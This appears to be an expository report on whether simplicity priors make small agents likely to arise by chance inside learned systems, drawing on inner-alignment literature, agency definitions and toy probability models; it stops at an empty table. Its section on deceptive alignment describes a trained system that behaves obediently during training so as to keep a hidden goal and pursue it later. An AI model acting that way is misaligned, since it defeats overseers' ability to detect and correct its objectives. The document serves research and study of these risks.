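# Whether simplicity priors favour small agents arising by chance inside learned systems

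## Learned systems, simplicity priors and the inner alignment problem

A learned system is a program or neural network that a computer found by searching, rather than one that a person wrote. Most AI systems in use today are learned. Engineers choose a task and a way to score candidates on it, and an algorithm searches for one that scores well. Nobody specifies how that candidate works inside. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, have worried for years that such a candidate may be an agent, meaning something that has a goal and chooses actions to achieve it.

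A less familiar version of the worry is that a small agent could arise by chance inside a large network, which has room for many small computations besides the ones that do its job. Small computations are more likely than large ones to arise by chance. So if agents can be small, perhaps a search that is random or favours simple solutions will produce a system that contains a small agent more often than a system that is an agent as a whole.

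### Training as a search

A neural network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large network has billions of them. Before training, engineers set the parameters to random values, so a network meant to label photographs produces worthless labels at first. The training algorithm runs some photographs through the network, measures the error (the "loss"), calculates which tiny change to each parameter would lower it, and makes that change. After enough repetitions, the labels are mostly right. The standard training algorithm is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

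Each setting of a network's parameters is a point in a large space, and training moves the network from a random point to one where the loss is low. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) call the mapping from points in this space to behaviours the "parameter-function map". Different points can produce the same behaviour. For example, two networks may label every photograph the same way using different calculations.

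A good test score also leaves much about a model undetermined. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue that many settings of a model's weights do equally well on ordinary test data, much as the equation x + y = 10 has endlessly many solutions. They trained models repeatedly, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the starting values of the weights, and then ran stress tests on behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. Models with similar ordinary scores behaved differently on the stress tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Something other than the score therefore determines which of the high-scoring models training produces.

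### Simplicity priors

That something may be at least partly a bias towards simplicity. A simplicity prior is a probability distribution over programs or functions that gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. A program's description length is the number of bits needed to write it in some fixed language. In the standard version, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, a program of L bits gets weight 2^-L.

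Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, explains the number with coin tosses. Write a random program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, and the chance of hitting one particular string of L bits is a half multiplied by itself L times. (There is a technical condition: no valid program may be the opening stretch of another. It keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.)

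Under a simplicity prior that halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, programs of 10, 12 and 13 bits have weights of 1/1,024, 1/4,096 and 1/8,192. The shortest is therefore four times as probable as the middle one and eight times as probable as the longest. A hundred extra bits cut the weight by a factor of about 10^30, which is why arguments in this area often depend on which of two things takes fewer bits to specify.

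But weights add, so eight different programs of 13 bits together have as much weight as one program of 10 bits. A kind of program can therefore be probable because it has one very short member or a huge number of longer ones. Marcus Hutter's *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2007), a guide for non-specialists, traces Solomonoff's scheme to Occam's razor and to Epicurus' advice to keep every explanation that fits the data. The shortest programs dominate the sum, but the others stay in it. Prediction by this method, known as Solomonoff induction, discards every program that disagrees with the data so far and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

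A neural network has no program text whose bits can be counted, but a similar bias towards simplicity can still arise in it. If each weight were an on/off switch, and a behaviour needed ten particular switches set correctly while the rest could take any value, then one random setting in 1,024 would produce that behaviour, which is 2^-10 again. Behaviours that fix fewer parameters take up more of the space of possible settings. Real weights are not switches and they interact, so this only illustrates why a random network might favour simple functions.

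### Inner alignment

Much of the current vocabulary comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective represented within the system. The definition depends on how a system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search itself, although its designer did.

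Training algorithms are optimizers, since they search through parameters. Hubinger and colleagues ask what happens when the network that training finds is an optimizer too, for instance one that predicts the results of several plans and carries out the best. They name the training algorithm the base optimizer and a network of this sort a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". There are now two objectives in play, the one that training scores and the one that the network's own search uses. The inner alignment problem is the problem of making these two match. (Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a training objective that captures what the programmers wanted.)

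A system's learned objective might not match its training objective because training scores only the system's outputs. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. A network that plans routes to doors and a network that plans routes to red things get the same reward, so training doesn't distinguish them. In a maze with a blue door and red furniture, the second network would navigate competently to the furniture instead of the door.

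Hubinger and colleagues also say that when the training data do not distinguish between many objectives, most mesa-optimizers that score well will have a wrong one, because wrong objectives far outnumber right ones. People call this kind of inference a counting argument. It needs a premise about how much weight each possibility gets, which a simplicity prior would supply. Such a prior would not obviously favour safety. Hubinger and colleagues expect pressure towards short descriptions to favour mesa-optimizers, since "search for a route" can be a much shorter instruction than a list of every turn, and they expect some of the wrong objectives to be simpler than the right one.

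Hubinger's later post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) suggests a more hopeful use for the same idea, which is to shape a learning algorithm's inductive biases so that aligned systems become far more likely than misaligned ones. Inductive biases are whatever makes the algorithm favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Shaping them this way requires knowing what a given bias favours.

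The most worrying kind of mismatch is deceptive alignment, which many writers now call scheming. A deceptively aligned system performs well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for this. The system must have an objective that extends beyond the next parameter update, have some model of what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end.

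They illustrate it with a robot on a small grid that runs five times, twice in training and three times afterwards. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible, and it knows the whole arrangement. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective and it goes to A on the other four, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on both training runs, it keeps its objective and can go to B on all three later runs. In that case, an observer who saw only the training runs would think the robot was obedient.

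### The whole system or a part of it

Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean the trained network as a whole, and they say explicitly that it does not mean a "subsystem" or "subagent". The question about small agents concerns those subsystems and subagents.

So two more terms are necessary. A complete agent is a learned system that is, as a whole, one agent, with its own perception, model of the world, goal and choice of actions. An embedded agent is a part of a learned system that passes a test for being an agent by itself, whatever the right test is. (The phrase more often has another sense. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), use it for an agent that is a piece of the world it acts on.)

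A learned system might contain an embedded agent because the agent is useful. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a house-building agent that starts a sub-agent to handle the stairs, which causes trouble if the sub-agent cares only about stairs. But it is hard to see why a search that scores whole systems would favour an agent in one part of a network if that agent did nothing for the score. If such agents exist, they would have to be simple enough to arise by chance, which is why the argument is about priors.

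In 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, published *Open question*, a post he headed "weird stuff, very informal". He argued that searching for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past, in order to predict the future, may turn up what he called a daemon. This is a goal-directed process that predicts well only because doing so serves its own ends, perhaps because it has worked out that only good predictors survive the search. When conditions change, its "predictions" may become whatever helps it at the user's expense. Christiano did not know whether this was a real problem in general, though he was fairly convinced that it was one for Solomonoff induction. He suspected that selecting purely for computational efficiency would avoid the problem, and asked whether the smallest circuit for a task could be a daemon. He also thought that almost all realistic learning procedures involve a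 strong simplicity prior.

Christiano's daemon enters a learned system by scoring well. Demski's *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021) raised the possibility that deceptive agents are already there before training starts. This seems to follow from some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a random network already contains smaller networks capable of learning the task on their own.

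### Three different probabilities

These are worries about different things, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. "How probable is an agent inside the system?" can mean at least the following:

1. **In the prior.** Draw a program at random with weight 2^-L, or fill a network with random parameters. How often does the result contain an agent?
2. **Given good performance.** Throw away every draw that does the task badly. What share of the remaining weight belongs to systems with an agent inside?
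3. **After actual training.** Run SGD, or whatever the engineers really use, many times from random starting points. How often does the system at the end contain an agent?

Mingard and colleagues give exact definitions of the corresponding quantities for functions. Their prior is the probability that random parameters express a function f. Their posterior is the probability of f among the parameter settings that make no mistakes on the training set. Their third quantity is the probability that the training algorithm produces f, which measures the size of f's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training ends at f. A function specifies only which output goes with each input, so two networks can compute the same function even if only one of them contains an agent. Applying these definitions to agents therefore requires adding up the weight of programs or parameter settings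 instead of functions.

The three answers can differ widely. As an example, we can assume that the earlier programs of 10, 12 and 13 bits are the only ones, and that the task is to get through a maze to a door. (The lengths are invented and much too small, but only the differences between them matter.) The 10-bit program walks straight ahead and gets stuck. The 12-bit program follows the right-hand wall until it reaches the door. The 13-bit program contains a small planner, which we count as an agent, that keeps a map and searches it for a route.

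The three programs have prior weights in the ratio 8:2:1, so the program with the agent has a prior probability of 1/11, or about 9%. Conditioning on good performance rules out the straight-ahead walker and raises that probability to one third.

Suppose the training algorithm starts from the straight-ahead walker and makes small changes, keeping those that improve the score. Each step towards following the wall improves the score a little. A planner improves it only when its map, target and search all work, so a partial planner brings no gain. Hubinger and colleagues call this a matter of reachability, meaning that a step-by-step search can fail to reach a system that scores very well because all the systems near it score badly. In this example, every run ends with the wall-follower, so the share of runs that end with an agent is zero.

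If the door is instead on a free-standing block in the middle of the maze, someone who starts at the outer wall and never lets go of it will not find the door. The planning agent still has 9% of the prior, but its share given good performance is now 100%, because nothing else solves the maze. Training can produce the agent only if there is some path to it, and otherwise training fails.

Evidence that agents are rare among random programs is only weak evidence that they are rare among high-scoring ones. In a follow-up post, *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Demski argues that mesa-optimizers may fill only a small fraction of a rich space, but that a powerful search also selects only a small fraction, the programs that score highest. He expects the two fractions to overlap.

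Inferring that training will produce a program because the program performs well requires a separate premise. People often leave it unstated, but the post *How complex are myopic imitators* explicitly assumes that training to zero loss is equivalent to drawing a program at random, weighted by simplicity, from all those under some limit of length and running time that fit the training data perfectly. The author grants that this may seem terribly wrong. In the first maze, it would mean that one training run in three produced the planner, but the step-by-step search just described never produces it.

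## What makes part of a system an agent

Of the three maze programs above, only the one that kept a map and searched it counted as an agent. That gave agents 1/11 of the prior probability and a third of the probability conditional on good performance. But the wall-follower also reliably gets to the door. If that is enough to make a program an agent, then with the same programs and probabilities, agents have 3/11 of the prior probability and all of the probability conditional on good performance.

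Nobody can estimate how probable embedded agents are without defining an agent. Researchers have proposed several tests, which give different results even for a thermostat.

### Internal search

The strictest of these tests is Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, which requires a system to search internally for options that score well on an objective it represents. They meant the definition for whole networks, but it works equally well for a part of one if someone can inspect what that part computes.

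In *Selection vs Control*, written in response, Demski argues that this leaves out some powerful systems. A guided missile may keep a simple model of its target's position and calculate its course from a formula. If it never compares alternative courses, it has no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, even though it represents an objective and works out how to reach it. Demski says he isn't sure that real missiles work this way. A plant achieves complicated things in a complicated environment, apparently without representing a target anywhere. He thinks things become "agent-like" at some point before they contain explicit search.

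It is also unclear what counts as search. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski describes a continuum that starts with trying every possible strategy. Next come searches that use rules of thumb to skip most options, and then methods like Newton's, which still repeat a step but exploit the structure of the problem. After these come calculus, which finds an answer directly, without repetition; decision trees, which compute very little; and lookup tables, which just store the answers. The number of searchers someone counts depends on where they draw the line on this continuum.

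### Steering without search

Demski calls a system that searches internally a mesa-searcher, and uses mesa-controller for the wider class of systems that steer effectively towards an objective by any means, including thermostat-like feedback and memorized responses. He proposes drawing no line between searchers and non-searchers, because those that are equally effective at bringing about a bad outcome are equally concerning.

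Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that this covers any highly competent policy (a rule for choosing actions). Demski largely accepted the point and suggested excluding systems that are "totally myopic". A question-answering system that looks no further than its current answer doesn't push the world in any particular direction, however good its answers are. But he did not settle on a definition of "totally myopic", so this fix is incomplete.

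Ngo's objection is especially damaging when the purpose is to estimate probabilities. If every competent policy is an agent, then all systems that do the task well are agents by definition, as in the maze, whatever the priors or training.

Demski also considers a narrower test, which is whether a system represents its objective explicitly and combines it with knowledge of the world. The missile would pass this test and the plant would fail. He thinks the distinction matters for safety. A system may learn one bad habit by generalizing wrongly from its training data, but there is little reason to expect its other bad habits to serve the same end unless it organizes its strategies around an explicit objective.

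### Agents and devices

A different approach ignores mechanism and compares explanations of behaviour. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They call a system a device when they describe it directly as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by the goal it pursues. Given the inputs x and outputs y that someone has observed, with even odds to start with, Bayes' rule gives

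P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_d measures how well device descriptions explain the outputs y. It is the sum, over all device descriptions d, of 2^-(length of d in bits) times the probability that d gives to y. M_g is the sum, over goals, of each goal's weight times the probability that a mostly rational agent with that goal would have produced y. The weight can also depend on the goal's length. A mostly rational agent takes the best available action except for occasional errors.

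Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in treating the thermostat as a borderline case. It can be described as a device ("If the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or, in about the same length, as an agent ("Keep the temperature close to the setting"). If both descriptions take 20 bits and predict the behaviour perfectly, then M_d and M_g are each 2^-20 and the thermostat has a 50% probability of being an agent. If the agent description were three bits shorter, the probability would rise to 8/9. A falling stone is easier to classify, because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't.

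They tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons, and the possible devices were tables that chose the next move from the previous move and whatever was in front. There are 4^24 such tables if they are deterministic. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of "agent". It was still classed as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. When it ran in circles, the odds were more than 100 million to 1 in favour of "device". A triangle that turned right whenever it met a wall was also clearly classed as a device, so this test would probably give the same answer as the internal-search test for the wall-follower in the maze.

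*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small gridworlds. A more basic worry comes from McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), who prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that every deterministic policy is the uniquely best one for some combination of goal and environment. For example, a broken heater that never switches off is optimal if the goal is never to switch off. They say their work calls into question whether agents can, even in principle, be separated from non-agents by asking what their behaviour is optimal for. The earlier companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), treats agency as an optional way of describing a system rather than a property it has.

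The proof doesn't refute the 2018 formula, because a goal tailored to one behaviour can take as many bits to state as the behaviour itself, and then the agent description has no advantage over a device description. But the proof does mean that the result depends on which bits are counted. Orseau and colleagues count the bits needed to state the goal but not those needed to write the planner, whereas a device description has to include the planner if it uses one. If a general planner takes c bits to write, the odds for "agent" can never exceed roughly 2^c to 1, because "this planner, with this goal" is itself a device description only c bits longer than the agent description.

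### Where the part begins and ends

Orseau and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs. For an embedded agent, identifying these is much of the problem. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any judgement about agency depends on choices the observer makes beforehand, including where the system's boundary lies and what counts as a meaningful goal. In the paper's example, a neural network controls an agent's actions, and the boundary might enclose the whole network or only its last few layers, with the earlier layers treated as part of the environment. The paper leaves open how to choose.

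The whole system's behaviour may not show whether one of its parts is an agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that a brain doesn't lose its capacity for agency when the body cannot carry out its intentions. Similarly, part of a network could pass the agent test on its own inputs and outputs even if the rest of the network doesn't use those outputs.

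This report uses "embedded agent" in a different sense from Demski and Garrabrant. In their sense, a household robot is embedded because it is part of the house it acts on, though it may still be a complete agent in the sense used here. A search routine inside a larger program is embedded in this report's sense because the rest of the program surrounds it and passes on its inputs and outputs. The difficulties Demski and Garrabrant study, such as how an agent can reason about a world that includes itself, arise for the robot even if no part of it is an agent.

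### Four cases

| | Internal search | Effective steering | Agent or device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | About even |
| Lookup table of good chess moves | No | Yes | Agent, if the table is long |
| Chess program's search routine | Yes | Only if something plays its moves | Agent |
| Network that predicts a person | Unknown | Depends on the use of its predictions | Agent, with the person's goals |

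The lookup table behaves like an agent that wants to win at chess, although its mechanism only looks up moves. Listing good moves for a million positions takes about five million bits, at five bits a move. The rules of chess plus the goal of winning take far fewer, so the agent description is shorter. Orseau and colleagues say much the same about the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network reacts to a position without searching ahead, and a mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short.

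Whether the search routine has an objective depends on what we count as part of it. It typically calls a separate function that scores positions. If we include that function, the routine searches for moves that lead to good positions and has an objective. Without the function, the routine is a procedure for finding whatever another component rates highly.

The person-predicting network is the hardest of the four cases. A person plans, so a network that predicts the person well has to produce the results of planning, but it might use a similar search or some shortcut. Demski says he has no idea whether GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained to imitate human text, searches internally. The behavioural test also can't determine whether the goal is the network's or the person's, because "predict this person accurately" and "do what this person wants to do" fit accurate predictions equally well.

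A comment under *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* illustrates the danger with "Dr Nefarious", who wants to influence anyone who tries to predict him. If a model predicts him correctly, he controls what it tells its users, so the model can avoid his control only by predicting him incorrectly. The agent in this example is a person outside the model, though the model may need to contain something very like him to predict him correctly.

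Loosening the test for agency makes embedded agents smaller and more common. An artificial neuron adds up weighted inputs and, in the simplest kind, switches on when the total passes a threshold. Such a neuron with a negative weight on a temperature reading and a wire to a heater is a thermostat. A large untrained network has a vast number of neurons with negative weights, so if thermostats count as agents, many of its neurons need only the right connections to be agents, though those connections add complexity of their own. Adding a requirement to a test can only remove systems from the count, so agents under a stricter test can't be more probable than under a looser one, and the smallest of them can't be smaller.

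But the extra parts that qualify as agents under a looser definition are also less worrying. A single neuron is too small to represent the long-term objective and the model of the training process that deceptive alignment requires.

Demski's wide definition is sensible for preventing harm, since the harmless systems it includes are easy to guard against, but it works badly for counting agents. "Learned systems are full of small agents" may be true because the definition includes mechanisms as simple as thermostats. "An agent inside a learned system could scheme" may be true because the definition also includes planners. These two claims don't imply that learned systems are full of potential schemers, because they may be true of different kinds of agent.

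### Whether a rock contains agents

A commenter on Demski's post argued that this looser standard would apply even to a rock. If a random network "contains" deceptive agents because some of its many subnetworks would behave like them, then so does a rock, because someone who treats the rock as a huge mixture of computations can find deceptive agents among them too.

Philosophers know this problem from an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1988. Chalmers (1996) sets it out step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. Between 12:00 and 12:07, outside influences keep changing a rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Its states in the seven successive minutes can be named s1 to s7. A simple machine alternates between two states, A and B. If "A" means "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and "B" means "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through ABABABA,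 exactly as the machine does. The same trick works for any machine without inputs, however complicated.

Chalmers answers that the rock reproduces only one run. To implement a machine, a system must also behave correctly in circumstances that didn't arise, so that it would go from A to B however it got into A. This is a good answer for agents, since what makes something an agent is largely what it would do in other situations. But Chalmers also shows that the requirement is easy to meet for machines without inputs. An object needs only a part that runs reliably through a sequence of states, like a clock, and a part that stays wherever someone sets it, like a dial. He concludes that a theory of implementation needs a more suitable class of machines. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* disputes the appeal to circumstances that didn't arise.

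However this dispute is resolved, anyone who claims that an object contains an agent must supply a rule for locating the agent and reading it out. For questions about description length, the bits in that rule count towards the agent's description.

*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* observes that even a list of consecutive whole numbers "implements" any computation in Putnam's sense, by matching step N of the computation to the number N. Suppose the computation is a route of 1,000 moves through a maze, each north, east, south or west. Two bits specify a move, so an arbitrary route takes 2,000 bits. Reading the route from the numbers 1 to 1,000 requires a rule ("1 means north, 2 means north, 3 means west" and so on) that also takes 2,000 bits. The numbers contribute nothing, so any other thousand distinct marks would work as well.

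Now suppose a computer file stores the route with two binary digits for each move. The reading rule only has to match each pair of digits to a direction. There are 24 ways to assign four pairs to four directions, so the rule takes less than five bits, plus a few to specify where the route starts. The rule stays that short even if the route has a million moves, so the file, unlike the list of numbers, contains the route.

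The same comparison works for agents. Let K be the length of the shortest program that runs a given agent from scratch, and R the length of the shortest rule that recovers the agent from some object, including its responses to inputs it never received. The object then supplies at most K − R bits of the agent. For the rock, R is about as large as K, because the shortest way to write the rule is to include the agent's whole program.

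*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) makes a similar argument about computing effort. To use a waterfall that supposedly plays chess under a suitable reading of its states, someone would need a procedure that translates chess positions into waterfalls and waterfalls back into moves. Aaronson thinks this procedure would almost certainly solve the chess problem on its own. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) restates his conjecture as a test that also applies to other objects. The conjecture is that for any chess program with access to a waterfall, there is an equally good program with similar resource needs that doesn't use the waterfall.

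Even in a real network, specifying where an agent is can take many bits. Choosing 100 particular neurons out of a million takes about 1,470 bits, because there are roughly 2^1,470 possible choices. If the agent's own program would take only 1,000 bits, the claim that these 100 neurons form an agent may be no better than the claim about the rock, since the choice of neurons could hold all the information. If the agent instead occupies a single contiguous block, specifying which of a million places the block starts at takes only about 20 bits.

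This reply is weaker when other parts of the system decode the agent. A network might hold an agent in a scrambled form that no outside observer could easily recognize, while its later layers unscramble the agent's decisions and act on them. The reading rule is then part of the network, and an observer can run the network and watch what it does. So the rock objection is strongest against supposed agents that affect nothing, and weak against one that controls what the system does.

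### What "small" measures

The idea that small agents are more likely to arise by chance depends on measuring size the way the prior does. A simplicity prior measures size in bits of description. For a random network, as in the earlier example of the switches, size is closer to the number of parameters that need particular values, so a part with a thousand parameters may still count as small if most of them can take almost any value.

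A program's length doesn't determine how many steps it takes to run. A program that plans 20 moves ahead by trying every combination of four directions is short, but it has to examine about a trillion routes. Storing one good route takes 40 bits and almost no computation. A large lookup table takes many bits to store but few steps to use.

Orseau and colleagues encountered this difference when they considered replacing the simplicity prior for devices with a speed prior, which also penalizes computing time. The speed prior would penalize devices for their computation but not agents for their planning, so almost everything could look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal.

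The length of the description in their formula also differs from the size of the system. "It wants to win at Go" is only a few words, but a search would have to find AlphaGo's weights, or some other way of playing well, before those words described anything. A simplicity prior over programs penalises the complexity of the machinery that pursues the goal as well as that of the goal itself. It doesn't penalise running time, so an exhaustive planner can have a high prior probability. Most neural networks, however, do a fixed amount of computation for each input, and a planner that needs a trillion steps may not fit within that limit.

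## How often small agents turn up in random programs and networks

Without training or selection for performance, an agent can appear in a system only by chance. A toy model gives a rough idea of how likely this is. It treats the system as a string of coin tosses and the agent as one particular sequence of heads and tails.

### A pattern in a string of coin tosses

Take a string of N random bits, and pick a pattern of k bits before looking at it. The pattern could start at the first bit, the second bit, and so on up to the last place that leaves room for it, so it has N − k + 1 possible starting places. At each of them, the chance that all k bits match is 1/2^k. Adding up these chances gives

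expected copies = (N − k + 1) / 2^k

Neighbouring places overlap, so the matches aren't independent, but expected values add up whether or not events are independent.

In a random string of a million bits, a 20-bit pattern can start at 999,981 places and has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of appearing at each, so the expected number of copies is about 0.95. Doubling the pattern's length to 40 bits lowers the expected number to about one copy per 1.1 million strings.

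(An expected 0.95 copies is not a 95% chance of finding one, because some strings contain two or three. For most 20-bit patterns the chance of at least one copy is about 61%. For twenty 1s in a row it is only about 38%, because copies of that pattern come in clumps: a run of 21 contains two. When the expected number is tiny, it is nearly the same as the chance of finding a copy.)

### Why a part beats a whole

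Suppose a complete agent needs K particular bits. Since it is the whole system, it has only one place to be, and its chance is 1/2^K. The expected number of small agents is larger than this by a factor of

(N − k + 1) × 2^(K − k)

If the complete agent takes 60 bits and the small one takes 40, then in a string of a million bits the small agent's advantage is a factor of about a trillion. This is a factor of about a million for the many places where the small agent could be, multiplied by another factor of about a million for its being 20 bits shorter.

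Making the small agent ten bits shorter makes it about a thousand times more common. The system would have to be about a thousand times larger to produce the same increase through extra room.

The length of a given pattern that we can expect to find by chance therefore grows only with the logarithm of the system's size. A pattern of k bits should appear about once in N random bits when k is close to log2 N, so a million random bits should contain a given pattern of about 20 bits, a billion bits one of about 30, and a trillion bits one of about 40. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has 1.6 × 10^13 bits. If they were all random, we could expect to find a given pattern of at most about 44 bits, or five and a half characters of plain text. To expect a given pattern of 1,000 bits, we would need a string of about 10^301 bits.

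A large network has room for many small computations, but the size of the largest computation likely to arise there by chance hardly grows with the network.

### The cost of connections

An agent also needs inputs and some way to affect what the system does. If getting these connections right takes w further bits, the expected number of connected copies falls by a factor of 2^w. With w = 20, the expected number of connected copies of a 20-bit pattern in a million bits drops from 0.95 to about 9 in 10 million, the same as for a 40-bit pattern that needs no connections.

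Specifying one location among N takes log2 N bits, so a single pointer to the agent from elsewhere in the system cancels what the agent gains from having N possible locations. If one pointer is needed to supply the agent's input and another to read its output, w is about 40 bits in a system with a million locations. The choice of locations offsets only 20 of those bits, so the small agent is more probable than a complete agent only if it is more than 20 bits shorter. A complete agent doesn't need these pointers, because the system's inputs and outputs are its own.

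Some agents need fewer bits than this. In a fully connected network, every neuron in the first layer receives every input, so an agent there needs only suitable weights to get its inputs. Deeper neurons receive signals that earlier layers have mixed repeatedly, and the signal an agent needs may not be available to any of them. An agent with no connection to the outputs also needs fewer bits, but the objection about the rock casts doubt on agents of this kind.

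*Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (2011) reports the share of working programs among all possible programs for a given set of instructions, and how that share changes when the programs have more variables to choose from. With two variables, about 1 program in 760 worked. With 20 variables, about 1 in 470,000 did. That is a drop by a factor of about 620, or 9 bits, which is roughly what would happen if three references in the program each had to hit the right variable. This looks a lot like the difficulty of making the right connections by chance, since the added variables created more wrong places to connect to without requiring the working programs to be cleverer.

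### Many patterns would do

The number of different patterns that would count as agents pushes the other way. If M patterns of the same length would do, the estimate becomes

expected connected agents ≈ M × (N − k + 1) / 2^(k + w)

Suppose about a million (2^20) 40-bit patterns make acceptable agents. Without any connection penalty, the expected number of agents in a million random bits is 0.95, the same as for a single 20-bit pattern.

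As with the on/off switches earlier, bits that can take any value don't make an agent less likely to arise by chance. Its probability is the share of random strings that work. If 1 in 2^b of them works, the agent is as likely as setting b bits correctly at random, however large it looks.

*How Santa Fe Ants Evolve* (2013) examined programs that guide an artificial ant along a trail of food. In 6,000 runs, an evolutionary search produced 617 programs that led the ant to all the food, ranging in size from 13 to 509 nodes. But in 95.3% of them, what the paper calls the default schema had a size of only 5 or 7. Among successful programs that were generated at random instead of evolved, 98.2% had a schema of size 5. This suggests that a small core is responsible for the success of nearly all these programs and that much of the remaining code is unnecessary.

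This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for any real system. It assumes that the bits are fair and independent, and that the pattern occupies one continuous stretch, works wherever it lands, and isn't disturbed by its surroundings. Real programs routinely break these assumptions. The same bits may be an instruction in one place and data in another, and a random instruction next to the agent may overwrite its memory. The count would also rise enormously if an observer could assemble the pattern from bits anywhere in the string, a problem discussed later for untrained networks.

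The model also fixes N, which suits a network with a set number of parameters. Under a simplicity prior over programs, program length varies, and the chance of an agent arising by accident depends on how much weight the prior gives to very long programs.

The model is useful because it reduces the question to a proportion that an experimenter can sometimes measure by generating systems at random and counting how many work.

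### Random networks that balance a pole

The most direct measurements come from random weight guessing, in which researchers fill a network with random weights and test it without training. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio used this method in 2001 to show that some widely used test problems were trivial. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, turned it into a way to measure how hard a control task is.

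The study used five standard tasks and three very small networks: one with no hidden layer, one with a hidden layer of four neurons, and one with two such layers. For each combination of task and network, it drew 10,000 sets of weights from a normal distribution and ran each resulting network for 20 episodes.

The easiest task was CartPole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Over 3% of the networks with no hidden layer solved it, averaging above 195 out of 200. Such a network has four weights for scoring "left" and four for scoring "right", and it picks the action with the higher score. Only the differences between the two sets matter, so a random network needs just four numbers to be roughly right. A 3% success rate is about the chance of guessing five random bits correctly.

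The other tasks were much harder to solve by guessing. In the continuous version of MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, and a score of 90 counts as solved. The best network with two hidden layers scored 96, but fewer than 10 in 10,000 reached 90. No network without a hidden layer scored above zero. In the version with discrete controls, the best score was −120, short of the target of −110. The pendulum swing-up task required −140, and the best of 30,000 networks scored −635.

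Adding bias terms (adjustable constants added to each neuron's inputs) made random networks worse on most tasks. Oller and colleagues found this surprising because networks with bias terms can do everything that networks without them can. In the toy model, the constants are extra values that can be wrong by chance.

Like thermostats, the networks that balance a pole are controllers in Demski's wide sense but not searchers, because a network that compares two weighted sums is too simple to carry out a search. Oller and colleagues didn't test for planning, but even their largest networks have very little capacity for it, with at most eight hidden neurons and no memory.

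These networks are also whole systems, not parts of larger ones. Suppose we divide a random network of a million weights into 125,000 separate blocks of eight. If 3% of the blocks can balance a pole, the network contains about 3,750 pole-balancers. But each works only if its four inputs carry the right four measurements. If each input has to come from one particular neuron out of a thousand, getting the connections right by chance takes about 10 bits of luck per input, or 40 in all, compared with about 5 for the controller itself. The expected number of correctly connected pole-balancers then falls from 3,750 to about 3 billionths.

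Success rates like these may be a poor guide to how sophisticated a task is, even if they are stable. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (2026) tested randomly weighted networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons on robot-arm tasks. Two measures of difficulty based on these networks' scores put the tasks in the wrong order, and statistical tests ruled out chance as the explanation. Changing the distribution of the weights made no visible difference to the scores, which agrees with the 2020 results.

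### Every small program for a foraging task

Programs that are small enough can all be listed instead of sampled. *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions* (Ma and Hermundstad, 2024) lists every distinct program with up to five internal states for a task that neuroscientists often give to animals. The animal repeatedly chooses between two ports. One is more likely to give a reward, but the better port occasionally changes without warning.

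Each state of a program specifies which port to try, and the next state depends on whether that try is rewarded. The best two-state program repeats its choice after a reward and switches otherwise, a strategy called "win-stay, lose-go". Ma and Hermundstad used it as the threshold for a good program.

They also checked which good programs track something like a belief. An ideal observer would use Bayes' rule to update the probability that a given port is the better one. A small program can approximate this if its states form a line from "confident in one port" to "confident in the other", and rewards and failures move it along that line.

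| Largest number of states | Programs | Good | Good and belief-tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
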